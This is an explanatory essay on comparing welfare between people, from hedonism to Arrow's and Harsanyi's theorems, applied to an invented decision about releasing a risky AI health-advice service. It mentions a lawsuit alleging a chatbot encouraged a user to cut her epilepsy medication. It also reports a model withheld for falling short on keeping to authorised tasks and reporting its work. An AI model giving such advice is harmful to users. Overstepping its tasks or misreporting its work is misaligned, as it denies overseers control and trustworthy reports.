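# Comparing welfare between people, and threshold rules for limiting AI deployment

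## The decision to release a risky AI system, and the terms needed to discuss it

An interpersonal comparison of welfare is a judgement that one person is better off than another, or that one person gains or loses more than another. Doctors make such judgements when they choose which patient to see first, and governments make them when they adopt a policy that helps some citizens and harms others. Economists and philosophers have disputed since at least the 1930s whether these judgements have any sound basis. The dispute bears on artificial intelligence because a company that releases a risky AI system may benefit many people and gravely harm a few, and to justify the release it needs some view of how the harms compare with the benefits. It could instead set a limit on harm in advance and refuse to release any system that would exceed it. Some AI laws and company policies already contain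 such limits.

### An invented release decision

In this hypothetical example, where all figures are invented, a company has built an AI service that gives health advice. It can release the service fully, release it with restrictions, or hold it back. Under a full release, 10 million people use the service and each gains 0.0001 healthy life-years, or about 53 minutes, where a healthy life-year is one year of life in full health. But the service also gives some bad advice, and 20 users die of it, losing 40 healthy life-years each. Under a restricted release, 6 million people use the service and each gains the same amount, but two die of bad advice, also losing 40 healthy life-years each. If the company holds the service back, nobody gains or loses anything.

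The simplest way to decide is to add up the healthy life-years.

| Option | Gains | Losses | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10,000,000 × 0.0001 = 1,000 | 20 × 40 = 800 | +200 |
| Restricted release | 6,000,000 × 0.0001 = 600 | 2 × 40 = 80 | +520 |
| Holding back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By this simple sum, the restricted release is best, and the full release is still better than withholding the system, despite its 20 deaths. Lifting the restrictions would add 4 million users and 400 healthy life-years, but it would also cause 18 more deaths and 720 lost years.

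The sum assumes that a healthy year of one person's life counts as much as a healthy year of anyone else's. It also assumes that minutes spread across many people add up to years, so that 53 minutes for each of 400,000 people offset the 40 years that one person loses. Both assumptions are judgments about value, not facts about the service. Suppose a critic holds that a year taken from someone who dies should count double. The full release then nets 1,000 − 1,600 = −600, which is worse than holding back, while the restricted release still nets 600 − 160 = +440. The company and its critic could agree on the number of deaths and the minutes gained and still disagree about whether a full release does more good than harm.

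Real companies face much the same choice with far worse information. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), the company began in January by offering a small group of early users a health service that lets them connect their medical records. The group excluded people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In July, OpenAI opened a revised version to adults across the United States. By then, more than 300 million people a week were asking its chatbot health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

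It is hard to establish how much harm such a service does. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the January service could tell how urgently a patient needs care. They gave it 60 patient descriptions written by clinicians, each in 16 variants, and compared its advice with the judgement of three physicians. Where the physicians saw a clear emergency, the service advised a visit within 24 to 48 hours, instead of the emergency department, in 33 of 64 responses (52%). However, all 64 responses came from two clinical scenarios, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and the asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further 128 responses about four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, the service never understated the urgency.

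OpenAI's own results for a newer model look much better. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a panel of physicians rated the model's answers above those written by other physicians with unlimited time and internet access. It also reports that the share of health answers flagged by the company's monitors for a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months.

None of these figures can be converted into deaths or healthy life-years, and individual cases are not enough to estimate those totals. Business Standard's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* describes a lawsuit of October 2026 in which the parents of a 31-year-old woman allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to cut down her epilepsy medication before she died. OpenAI replied that the case involved an older version. Even if a court accepts the allegation, we cannot infer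 from one death how many others there have been, or how many users the same service sent to hospital in time. The invented case leaves out this uncertainty to isolate the problem of comparing the people.

### Three accounts of welfare

A company with perfect figures for healthy life-years would still know only about health. Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. Health is plausibly only part of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. Welfare also differs from other kinds of value, since a gift to charity may be morally good without being good for the giver. Welfare can be negative, as it is for someone in such lasting agony that their life is worse for them than no life at all.

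Philosophers usually sort accounts of welfare into three families, following an appendix to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonism, the oldest of the three, holds that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, measured a pleasure mainly by its intensity and duration. In a well-known thought experiment that challenges this measure, a soul waiting to be born may choose between 80 years of rich human life and the life of an oyster, which feels only a faint pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. If Bentham is right, a long enough oyster life must be the better choice, but many people say they would refuse it at any length. The release decision also involves weighing a great many tiny goods against one large one, though in that case the tiny goods belong to different people.

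Robert Nozick's experience machine is an objection to every account of welfare based only on states of mind. The machine would give its users any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel, and they would not know they were plugged in. Nozick thought plugging in would be a serious mistake because people want to do things, not just experience doing them. Hedonists can reply that this intuition is useful without being true. People who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it, so they do better if they believe novels and friendships matter for their own sake.

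According to the second family of theories, welfare is getting what one wants. This account explains what has gone wrong for the would-be novelist on the machine, who wants to write a novel but does not write one. However, the account owes its popularity more to economics. Pleasure is hard to measure, but choices can be observed, and economists could use them to rank each person's preferences.

People can want things that do them no good. Parfit imagined a free, endless supply of a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving for itself every morning. Taking it would satisfy a strong desire every day, yet there seems to be no reason to start. Some theorists therefore count only the desires that a person would have if fully informed. But a fully informed person may still want things that do her no good. John Rawls's example is a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options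 and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. The underlying objection, which goes back to Aristotle, is that people want things because they think them good, and wanting them does not make them good.

The remaining accounts list objective goods, such as knowledge and friendship, that improve a life for reasons other than pleasure or satisfied desire. Critics call these accounts elitist because they imply that something can be good for people who neither enjoy it nor want it. One reply is a hybrid view, on which the listed goods benefit only people who enjoy or want them.

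Losing 40 years of healthy life is usually grave under all three families, since it takes away pleasures, defeats plans and ends friendships. They are more likely to differ on the value of the 53 minutes. A user who spends the extra time bored gains almost nothing on the hedonist account. She may gain more on the preference account if she badly wanted the time, and on a list account her gain depends on what she does with it.

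The choice of account also affects how hard it is to compare welfare between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out that these comparisons are hardest to justify if welfare is a matter of feeling, because only the person who has a feeling has access to it. Outsiders have more evidence about whether someone's preferences are satisfied or whether they have objective goods.

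### Levels, units and limits

Comparisons between people come in two main kinds, which List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, states precisely. Write Wᵢ(x) for the welfare of person i under option x. A level comparison is about how well off two people are: person i under option x is at least as well off as person j under option y, or Wᵢ(x) ≥ Wⱼ(y). A unit comparison is about the size of their gains or losses. It gives the ratio between i's change in welfare and j's:

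[Wᵢ(x₁) − Wᵢ(y₁)] ÷ [Wⱼ(x₂) − Wⱼ(y₂)] = λ

List's everyday example of a unit comparison is a cook who switches from Marmite pâté to chocolate crêpes. The cook judges that the switch helps the guest who finds Marmite revolting far more than it hurts the guest who loves it. In the release decision, using the plain sum means comparing the change for a user who dies with the change for a user who benefits, which gives λ = −40 ÷ 0.0001, or −400,000.

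We can know how two people's gains compare without knowing which of them is better off. Suppose Ann's welfare rises from 20 to 30 and Ben's from 70 to 75. Ann gains twice as much as Ben, and Ben is better off throughout. If Ben's scale started in the wrong place and his true figures are 10 and 15, Ann still gains twice as much, but she is the one who is better off. Conversely, an observer may be quite sure that a healthy person is better off than a very sick one and have no idea by how much.

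Aggregation means combining different people's gains and losses into one overall judgement. One way is to add them up, which lets enough small gains outweigh any loss. Some philosophers reject this and accept only limited aggregation, under which lesser claims can together outweigh a grave one only if each is serious enough to count against it.

A threshold rule instead forbids or restricts an action once it passes a stated limit. The limit often combines severity (how bad a harm is for the person who suffers it) with scope (how many people it reaches). In the invented case, the severity of each death is 40 healthy life-years lost, and the scope is 20 people under the full release and two under the restricted one. If the rule forbade any release that kills more than ten people, an arbitrary number, it would forbid the full release and permit the restricted one. People could apply this rule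 without deciding how many minutes of health make up for a death.

Because the rule is so simple, it would forbid the full release even if each of the 10 million users gained a whole healthy year. It also doesn't help in choosing between the restricted release and no release, since it permits both.

In practice, companies mix the two ways of thinking. When OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said of safety decisions in general that "there's a trade-off", and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for keeping to its authorised tasks and reporting its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). A trade-off requires weighing benefits against drawbacks, whereas a bar is a threshold, here for the model's behaviour rather than the number of people it might hurt.

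A threshold rule still requires some comparison between people. Death is easy to classify as grave, but if the rule also covers injuries, somebody has to judge whether one person's lost hand and another person's two years of severe depression both count as grave. That judgement is coarser than the ratio in the plain sum, because it only involves placing each harm on one side of a line or the other. List describes a similarly coarse comparison of welfare itself, which places each person above, below or exactly on a line that means the same for everyone.

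The usefulness of threshold rules therefore depends on how precisely welfare can be compared between people and how much precision the rules need. The economist Lionel Robbins, the classic sceptic about such comparisons, wrote in 1932 that "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people." Taken literally, this would rule out even the easiest comparisons, such as one in Pivato's *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2010). Zara, her family and her friends are healthy, comfortable and safe, while Juan and those close to him are suffering in a concentration camp. Zara is better off on any notion of welfare. But Pivato grants that if the two lived in similar circumstances and scored about equally on every measure, there might be no way to tell which of them was better off.

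Pivato adds that many public decisions need only the crude kind of comparison, such as whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague. In the invented case, a crude comparison between any two people is enough to show that losing 40 years is worse than missing 53 minutes. But to judge the full release, the company must weigh each death against the gains of 500,000 users, so it needs to know how many times worse a death is than missing 53 minutes.

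## What each way of adding up welfare needs to know

Only some ways of combining people's welfare require a ratio such as 500,000 to one. A company that always chose the option whose worst-off person fares best would have to work out who that person is under each option, but not how much anyone gains. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen published a framework for stating exactly what information each rule uses.

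In Sen's framework, each person has a utility function, which gives every option a number, higher for options that are better for that person. A list of these functions, one per person, is a profile. A social welfare functional is a rule that turns any profile into an overall ranking of the options. One such rule ranks options by the sum of everyone's numbers, and another, maximin, ranks them by how well off the worst-off person is in each.

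Welfare numbers are partly conventional, like degrees Celsius and Fahrenheit. *Ethics without numbers* (Nebel 2023) explains that infinitely many profiles represent the same facts about welfare equally well, and that in Sen's framework a rule must give the same ranking for all of them. An assumption about comparability is therefore a list of rescalings that must leave the ranking unchanged. The less we can compare, the longer this list is, and the fewer rules meet the requirement.

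Suppose Clara and Dan face two options. Option x gives Clara 2 and Dan 5, and option y gives them 4 each.

| Change to the numbers | x | y | Higher sum | Better for the worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 5) | (4, 4) | y, 8 to 7 | y, 4 to 2 |
| Triple Dan's | (2, 15) | (4, 12) | x, 17 to 16 | y, 4 to 2 |
| Subtract 3 from Dan's | (2, 2) | (4, 1) | y, 5 to 4 | x, 2 to 1 |
| Cube everyone's | (8, 125) | (64, 64) | x, 133 to 128 | y, 64 to 8 |

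If nothing fixes the size of Dan's unit relative to Clara's, we can triple his numbers without changing any fact about him, and x then has a larger sum than y. The sum therefore needs unit comparisons. It does not need level comparisons, since moving Dan's zero by 3 leaves y ahead by one. Maximin needs level comparisons but not unit comparisons. Its answer changes when Dan's zero moves, but not when we cube every number, because cubing preserves the order of everyone's levels.

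### Rankings without comparisons

The economist Kenneth Arrow had asked in 1951 what a rule can do with the least information, when all it has is each person's ranking of the options. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, states Arrow's four conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces a consistent ranking whatever rankings people have.
- Independence: the overall ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
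- Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, then x ranks above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else prefers.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four when there are at least three options. Majority voting, for instance, fails the first. If one voter ranks the options x, y, z; another y, z, x; and a third z, x, y, majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x.

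The two-person case shows why there must be a dictator. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, start from independence, unrestricted domain and the condition that two options are equally good if everyone is equally well off in both. Together these imply that only the welfare numbers matter, so the rule amounts to a single ranking of pairs such as (2, 5) and (4, 4). Without comparisons between people, we may rescale Clara's and Dan's numbers separately, in any way that preserves each person's own order. Rescaling can turn any conflict between them into any other, so the rule must settle every conflict the same way, whether for Clara, for Dan or as a tie. But the conflicts can't all be ties. If (2, 5) tied with (4, 4), then (3, 6) would too, so (2, 5) would tie with (3, 6), although both people are better off in (3, 6). The rule must therefore side with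 the same person in every conflict, which makes that person a dictator.

### Strength of preference without comparisons

Economists call utilities cardinal if they show how strongly a person prefers one option to another, not just which one they prefer. We can stretch a person's scale and shift its zero, but not change the relative sizes of the gaps between options. Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility still holds with cardinal utilities if each person's scale can be stretched and shifted independently of everyone else's.

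Blackorby and Bossert's proof is short. Under independence, the ranking of two options can depend only on people's numbers for those two options. Dan's are 5 and 4. Multiplying by 99 and subtracting 395 turns them into 100 and 1, and some stretch and shift will produce any other pair in the same order, so the size of the gap carries no information. It would be meaningful only in comparison with Dan's gap between other options, and the rule can't use that comparison under independence.

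Some rules therefore give up independence. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli 2022) gives two examples. One is the Borda count, which gives an option one point for each option a person ranks below it. The other, relative utilitarianism, sets each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1, then adds the scores. Under relative utilitarianism, tripling Dan's numbers makes no difference, but changing an option that nobody would choose can change the result. If the third option is (0, 0), y beats x by 1.8 to 1.5, but if it is (−4, 3), x beats y by 1.75 to 1.5.

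Relative utilitarianism gives an alarming answer in the invented release decision. Suppose the company has only these three options, and everyone who gains or dies under the restricted release would also do so under the full one. Gaining 53 minutes then moves a user's score from 0 to 1, and dying moves it from 1 to 0. Counting the 20 who die separately from the 10 million, the full release scores 10,000,000, the restricted release 6,000,018 and holding back 20. The full release wins because one death counts the same as one person missing out on 53 minutes. Adding more options, including some in which the other users would die, would give a very different result.

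Baccelli thinks that rules like this still depend on comparisons between people. Early social choice theorists took Arrow's theorem to show that comparisons of welfare are necessary, and their successors usually reply that one can drop independence instead. But relative utilitarianism compares where each person stands between their own worst and best options, and the Borda count compares the positions of options in people's rankings. Baccelli concludes that any acceptable rule compares something between people, whether or not it is welfare. The release decision supports this, since the rule sets a terrible rate of exchange between deaths and minutes.

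Baccelli also describes a way out that keeps independence. If each person's scale has a real zero and everyone is above it, we can multiply the numbers instead of adding them. Option y then beats x by 16 to 10, and still wins, by 48 to 30, if we triple Dan's numbers. But the zero must be right. If we subtract 3 from Dan's numbers, the options tie at 4.

### Comparing levels

If we can tell who is better off than whom, but not by how much, the ranking of options must stay the same whenever we rescale everyone's welfare in the same order-preserving way. Blackorby and Bossert report that if a rule also treats people alike, satisfies Pareto and never jumps in response to tiny changes in welfare, it must rank options by the welfare of whoever holds one fixed position, such as the worst off, the best off or the person in the middle.

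Maximin belongs to this group. Leximin refines it by breaking ties on the welfare of the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. If the users in the release decision would otherwise be equally well off, both rules rank holding back first, because somebody loses 40 years under either release. Leximin then ranks the restricted release above the full one, because 18 fewer people die. No benefit to the millions of other users could change this order.

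A rule that uses only level comparisons cannot give the worse off some extra weight without giving them absolute priority. To give them only some extra weight, we would have to know how large the gains are. Nebel restates a result of the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers about rules that treat people alike, rank an option higher if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, and ignore people whom the choice does not affect. If such a rule uses only level comparisons, it must give absolute priority either to the worst-off person affected or to the best-off. Adding a condition against favouring the better off leaves only leximin.

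### Comparing gains and losses

*Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1976) compares sets of conditions that differ mainly in what a planner knows about people's welfare. Roberts reports that if the planner can compare people's gains and losses but not their levels of welfare, only weighted sums meet Sen's versions of Arrow's conditions, and that if the rule must also treat people alike, only the unweighted sum does.

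In the two-person case, if only units of welfare can be compared between people, we may shift each person's zero separately. Suppose x is (2, 5), and we invent an option (4, 3) with the same total. Subtracting 1 from Dan's numbers gives (2, 4) and (4, 2), which differ only in who gets what, so a rule that treats people alike must rank them equally. Shifting Dan's zero doesn't change the ranking, so x and (4, 3) must also rank equally. But y, which is (4, 4), is better than (4, 3) for Dan and no worse for Clara, so y is better than x, as the sum implies. The same steps work for any two pairs of numbers.

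The sum needs more than a judgment of which of two changes is larger. Roberts imagines one person who gains more than either of two others loses. The two losses together may still exceed the gain, and we can't tell whether they do from the order of the three changes. Roberts proves that if a rule may use only the order of the gains and losses between the two options at hand, it can give weight to just two people. With more options available, we can build up a ratio by finding changes of equal size and laying them end to end. In the release decision, going from a gain worth 53 minutes to one more than 500,000 times as large would take 19 doublings, and somebody would have to judge each one.

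### Levels and units together

In *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*, Maskin calls it "somewhat arbitrary" to allow comparisons of gains but prohibit comparisons of levels, and derives a similar result with both allowed. Allowing comparisons of levels makes leximin possible again, and Maskin excludes it by requiring that tiny changes in welfare not cause jumps in the ranking. The table, based mainly on Blackorby and Bossert, shows which rules remain if they must satisfy Pareto and independence, treat people alike and ignore unaffected people. It also leaves out rules that favour the better off.

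| What we can compare | Rescalings that must not matter | Rules that remain | Release decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's ranking only | Any that preserves order, separately for each person | None; only a dictatorship satisfies Pareto and independence | No answer |
| Each person's own gains and losses | A separate stretch and shift for each person | None, as above | No answer |
| Levels between people | Any that preserves order, the same for everyone | Leximin | Hold back |
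| Units between people | The same stretch for everyone, separate shifts | The sum | Restricted release |
| Levels and units | The same stretch and shift for everyone | The sum or leximin | Depends on the rule |
| Levels, units and a common zero | The same stretch for everyone, no shift | The sum, leximin, and some sums of transformed welfare, such as one giving extra weight to negative welfare | Depends on the rule |

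Even being able to compare both levels and units of welfare between people leaves little choice of rule. Consider a rule for two people that gives two thirds of the weight to whoever is worse off. It ranks (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equal. Roberts points out that any rule that uses only this information and ranks those two as equal must also rank (10, 10) as equal to (9, 12) and to (6, 18), since these differ from (8, 14) only by a rescaling. The rule therefore cannot give inequality more weight as the gap widens. Its rankings also cannot depend on whether everyone is destitute or everyone is rich, because adding the same amount to all the numbers changes no comparison.

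### Harsanyi's argument from risk

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi argued for the sum in a different way, based on choices between gambles. He used a measure named after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose 20 more healthy years for certain are as good for Clara as a coin toss between 50 more years and none. If zero years have a utility of 0 and 50 years have a utility of 1, then 20 years have a utility of 0.5.

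Harsanyi's aggregation theorem has three conditions, which Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out. Each person's ranking of gambles obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, which allow us to rank gambles by their probability-weighted average utility. The overall ranking obeys them too. Finally, if a gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and it is better overall if it is also better for someone. It follows that a sum can represent the overall value of any gamble p:

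V(p) = Σᵢ Σₓ p(x) uᵢ(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of outcome x, and uᵢ(x) is person i's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for it, on a suitably chosen scale.

Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that these utilities need not measure welfare. Clara's 0.5 might mean that 20 years are worth half as much to her as 50, or it might partly reflect caution about risk. Suppose everyone's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of their welfare. Then welfare levels of (0, 9) have more total welfare than (4, 4), 9 to 8, but less total utility, 3 to 4. Harsanyi's theorem would then support a rule that favours the worse off, and utilitarianism would be false.

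Harsanyi replied that if we are going to choose policies by adding up these utilities, refusing to call them welfare only hides that we are utilitarians. Greaves offers a better defence, arguing that words such as "well-being" had no exact quantitative meaning before decision theory. Similarly, calling one cubic package "twice as big" as another is unclear until we know whether this refers to length, area or volume. Harsanyi gave "well-being" one permissible meaning and showed that utilitarianism, in that sense, follows from his conditions.

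This defence works only for people who had no definite measure in mind. If welfare means healthy life-years, as in the company's plain sum, then 20 years are 40% of 50 years regardless of which gambles are good for Clara, and a utility of 0.5 measures something else. Greaves also accepts the criticism that Harsanyi established at most a weighted sum. His theorem guarantees that some choice of scales makes the sum work, but it does not identify those scales, so whether we should triple Dan's numbers is still an open question.

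### Welfare without numbers

Nebel thinks Sen's framework is wrong to apply rules to numbers, because a person's welfare is no more a number than their height is. If everyone's utility number doubles, either everyone is twice as well off or we have halved the unit, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, therefore proposed applying rules to quantities such as "2 utils" instead of the number 2. *Ethics without numbers* goes further and replaces the numbers with the levels of welfare they stand for.

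Once the numbers are gone, there is no unit left to change, and doubling everyone's welfare is a real improvement in their lives. The rescaling conditions then become claims about value, such as the claim that options should keep their order if everyone were really twice as well off under each of them. Nebel thinks we may reasonably deny this. For example, suppose a rule fixes some level of welfare λ, gives each person with welfare v a score of −e^(−v/λ), and adds up the scores. It ranks two people at λ (a total of −0.736) above one at λ/2 and one at 2λ (−0.742). If everyone's welfare is halved, the totals become −1.213 and −1.147, and the order reverses. In Sen's framework that reversal would disqualify the rule, even with a common zero. Nebel allows it because people are really worse off in the second case. Accepting such rules makes it possible to give some priority to the worse off even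 when some lives are worse than nothing.

Nebel's approach also undermines the argument that unit comparisons lead to the plain sum. One step in that argument treated (2, 4) and (4, 2) as the same distribution with the people swapped. But if we cannot compare levels, assigning 4 to both Clara and Dan does not mean they are equally well off. To repair the argument, we have to assume that equal gains count equally no matter who receives them, which is almost the same as assuming the conclusion.

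A rule may also refer to a fixed level of welfare even if we can compare only levels. Nebel compares this to a rock collector who accepts only rocks above a certain point on the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by hardness without measuring the gaps between them. Sen's conditions would exclude a fixed level, because an order-preserving rescaling can move people across it. Allowing one permits rules that count how many people fall below a severity line.

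Nebel finds a way around Arrow's theorem even without comparing welfare between people. For each person, Nebel's rule takes a fixed gain as a yardstick, measures that person's other gains and losses against it, and adds up the results. Critics can object that we could never discover the right yardsticks, since nothing about each person's welfare, taken separately, indicates what they are. Nebel replies that the correct ranking may be partly unknowable, and that some options will rank above others whatever the yardsticks are. That may be a good answer about which ranking is correct, but it gives the company little help. To weigh a death against 500,000 gains of 53 minutes, the company would need to know the yardsticks for both groups of users, and choosing them amounts to choosing the exchange rate between the groups.

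## Can the satisfaction of preferences be compared between people?

Setting an exchange rate between two groups of users requires comparing satisfaction between people, and Robbins (1932) argued that science cannot make such comparisons. He was criticizing a popular argument for redistributing income. Its first step is that the more income a person has, the less she values a little more of it. Its second step is that a rich man therefore values an extra pound less than a poor man does, so moving money from the rich to the poor raises total satisfaction, as long as production does not suffer. Robbins accepted the first step, which compares one person at two levels of income, but rejected the second because it compares two people.

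If two economists disagree about which of two goods a person prefers at given prices, they can ask her or watch what she does. These methods can't settle whether one man gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than another gets from £2,000. Each man may insist that he gets more, but neither can look into the other's mind, and a blood test wouldn't measure their satisfaction.

Robbins knew that people compare satisfactions every day, but he attributed these comparisons to convention. Western democracies assume, for some purposes, that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. Robbins thought that if a visitor from another civilisation said members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as members of a lower caste, we might be indignant but could not refute him.

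### Three versions of the doubt

Robbins's argument mixes three claims. The first is that nobody can know whose satisfaction is greater, even if there is a fact about it. He says the case for redistribution rests on assumptions that nobody can verify, "whether they are true or false". The second is that there is no such fact, which he comes close to saying when he writes that we could not show the visitor to be wrong "in any objective sense". The third is that the comparison is a value judgement, or "essentially normative", as he puts it.

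The claim that nobody can know how one person's feelings compare with another's goes back at least to the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons, whom List quotes. Jevons thought that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another, but that if it were equally so for every pleasure and pain, its owner would behave just like everyone else. As Sevilla (2009) points out in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, this is a form of the problem of other minds. But the evidence is also compatible with other people having no feelings at all, and few economists doubt that they have some. It is simpler to suppose that people with similar bodies and behaviour have similar feelings, and anyone who thinks his own caste is different owes us some explanation of why. In *Simulation theory and interpersonal utility comparisons reconsidered*,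 Rossi (2014) argues more specifically that people judge what others feel by simulating their states of mind, and that under certain conditions this may be reliable enough to count as science.

List uses an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine to examine the claim that there is no fact about how people's welfare compares. A linguist hears people say "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and Quine held that no behaviour could settle which, and that there was no further fact about which was right. People translate anyway, because long-standing conventions favour one translation. List suggests that we could settle comparisons of welfare in a similar way, by giving certain states the same value for everyone or by assuming a fixed link between welfare and something observable. We could then compare welfare even though the evidence alone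 did not determine the comparisons. However, the visitor could propose a different convention, and we would need some reason other than evidence to prefer ours.

That reason may well be a value judgement, but it does not follow that every comparison is one. Scarantino explains in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science* that Robbins separated comparisons of utility from judgements about what people ought to do, and thought that a case for redistribution needs both. Robbins did not want economists to stop giving advice. In his 1938 comment *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he called the practical implications of his dispute with another economist "very slender".

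The effect on economics was still large. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks launched what became known as the New Welfare Economics, which tried to assess policies without comparing utilities. A change passes its test if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never pay. Greaves and Lederman (2016) object in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* that this reintroduces the comparisons by assuming, implausibly, that an extra dollar adds the same welfare to everyone's life, rich or poor.

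### Hausman's argument

In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that the trouble lies in identifying welfare with the satisfaction of preferences. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a reply that shares its main title with Hausman's article, sets out three premises:

1. The only way to compare how well different people's preferences are satisfied is the zero-one rule, which gives everyone's worst state a score of 0 and everyone's best a score of 1.
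2. The zero-one rule is unfair.
3. If an account of welfare does not allow ethically acceptable comparisons between people, we should reject it.

Hausman concludes that welfare is not preference satisfaction. He does not conclude that nobody can compare welfare.

Most of the argument supports the first premise. Satisfaction here means that the world is as someone wants it to be, whether or not she feels better as a result. Suppose that all we know about two people, Ira and Jill, is how each ranks the possible states of the world. If both are at the top of their rankings, or both at the bottom, their preferences are equally well satisfied. If both are in between, we can't tell whose preferences are better satisfied.

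If we count the options above and below each of them, the result depends on how finely we divide the options. We could count a beach holiday as one option or as fifty, for example. Once the options include gambles, there are infinitely many above and below any position in the middle. Hausman adds that even a workable count would depend on what Ira and Jill can imagine, which has no moral importance. A ranking therefore gives us only three positions to compare: the top, the bottom and an undivided middle.

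A cardinal scale based on attitudes to gambles, as in Harsanyi's argument, provides more information, but it helps here only if it has limits. If Ira's and Jill's scales run on for ever in both directions, each of them is infinitely far from the top and from the bottom, wherever they are. If the scales are bounded, we can work out how far up each person is:

sᵢ(x) = [uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(worst)] ÷ [uᵢ(best) − uᵢ(worst)]

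For instance, if Ira is indifferent between his present life and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best state he can think of and a 20% chance of the worst, his score is 0.8.

Earlier defenders of the zero-one rule saw it as a fair way to treat people. Hausman thinks that anyone who takes the preference account literally must accept it, whether or not it is fair. If Ira and Jill are both at the bottom, neither has any satisfied preferences, so neither can have fewer than the other. Suppose also that Jill's preferences change until they match Ira's, while she stays at the bottom. The change leaves her no better or worse off in terms of her own preferences, and she is now as badly off as Ira, so she must have been as badly off as Ira before.

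Relative utilitarianism, which counted a death the same as missing 53 minutes, sets the ends of each person's scale using only the available options, whereas Hausman's scale covers everything the person has conceived of. A death would usually take up much more of Hausman's scale than missing 53 minutes would, but the results can still be strange. Suppose that Jill agrees with Ira about every gamble he can think of, but has also imagined something far better than anything he has imagined.

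| State | Ira's score | Jill's score |
|---|---|---|
| The best thing Jill has imagined | Not on his scale | 1 |
| The best thing Ira has imagined | 1 | 0.10 |
| An ordinary life without chronic pain | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| The same life with chronic pain | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| The worst thing either has imagined | 0 | 0 |

If both live the ordinary life without pain, Ira is ten times as well off as Jill by this measure. Curing Ira of pain raises his score by 0.20, while curing Jill of the same pain raises hers by only 0.02. A doctor who maximised the total score would therefore cure Ira rather than nine people like Jill, although all ten suffer the same pain and would take the same risks to end it.

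Under this rule, the release decision depends on the users' imaginations. Suppose they care only about healthy life-years, and that a year moves someone like Ira ten times as far up the scale as someone like Jill, so that it counts as 10 for Ira and 1 for Jill. If the users who die are like Jill and those who gain are like Ira, the full release is better, with a total of 1,000 − 80 = +920 against 600 − 8 = +592 for the restricted release. If the users who die are like Ira and those who gain are like Jill, the totals are 100 − 800 = −700 and 60 − 80 = −20. Both are negative, so the company should hold the service back.

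### Replies and other scales

Someone who believes welfare is preference satisfaction could say that only fully informed, rational preferences count, and that Jill's extravagant ones do not qualify. Hausman grants that this answers part of the objection, but he still finds the rule ethically implausible, since a rational person may also have a vivid imagination. Another defence is that preferences are only evidence of welfare. Hausman replies that economists would then need to explain what welfare is, and that preference satisfaction is too hard to measure to be good evidence of it anyway.

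Weintraub rejects the first premise, and we have some reason to doubt it. Greaves and Lederman describe a view on which the strength of a desire is a basic psychological fact that we can compare between people. For example, we say that one child wants another scoop of ice cream more than another child does. If such facts exist, two people at the bottom of their rankings may still differ, because one is missing things she desperately wants and the other is missing things he would only quite like. Nobody has worked this view out in detail, and it would still need a way to tell how strong a desire is.

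Another way to compare separate scales, which Greaves and Lederman give as an example, is to rank everyone's options from 1 upwards and treat each step as the same size for everyone. Hausman's point about counting applies to this method. Variance normalisation instead rescales each person's scores to have the same statistical spread. Suppose Ira scores four options at 1, 0, 0 and 0, while Jill scores them at 0, 1, 1 and 0. Under the zero-one rule, the first three options tie with a total of 1 each. Dividing each person's scores by their standard deviation, which is 0.43 for Ira and 0.5 for Jill, gives the first option 2.3 and the next two 2.0 each. Ira's favourite now wins because he cares about only one option. The result of variance normalisation also depends on which options we include.

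### Would you rather be someone else?

Kenneth Arrow and John Harsanyi tried to derive comparisons between people from their preferences by including preferences about being someone else. In an example from Greaves and Lederman, Makena prefers meat to fish and Laurence prefers fish to meat. Makena may also have a preference between eating meat as herself, with her own tastes, and eating fish as Laurence, with his. A ranking of such possibilities is called an extended preference ordering. It has the form of a level comparison, and it can also yield unit comparisons if it covers gambles.

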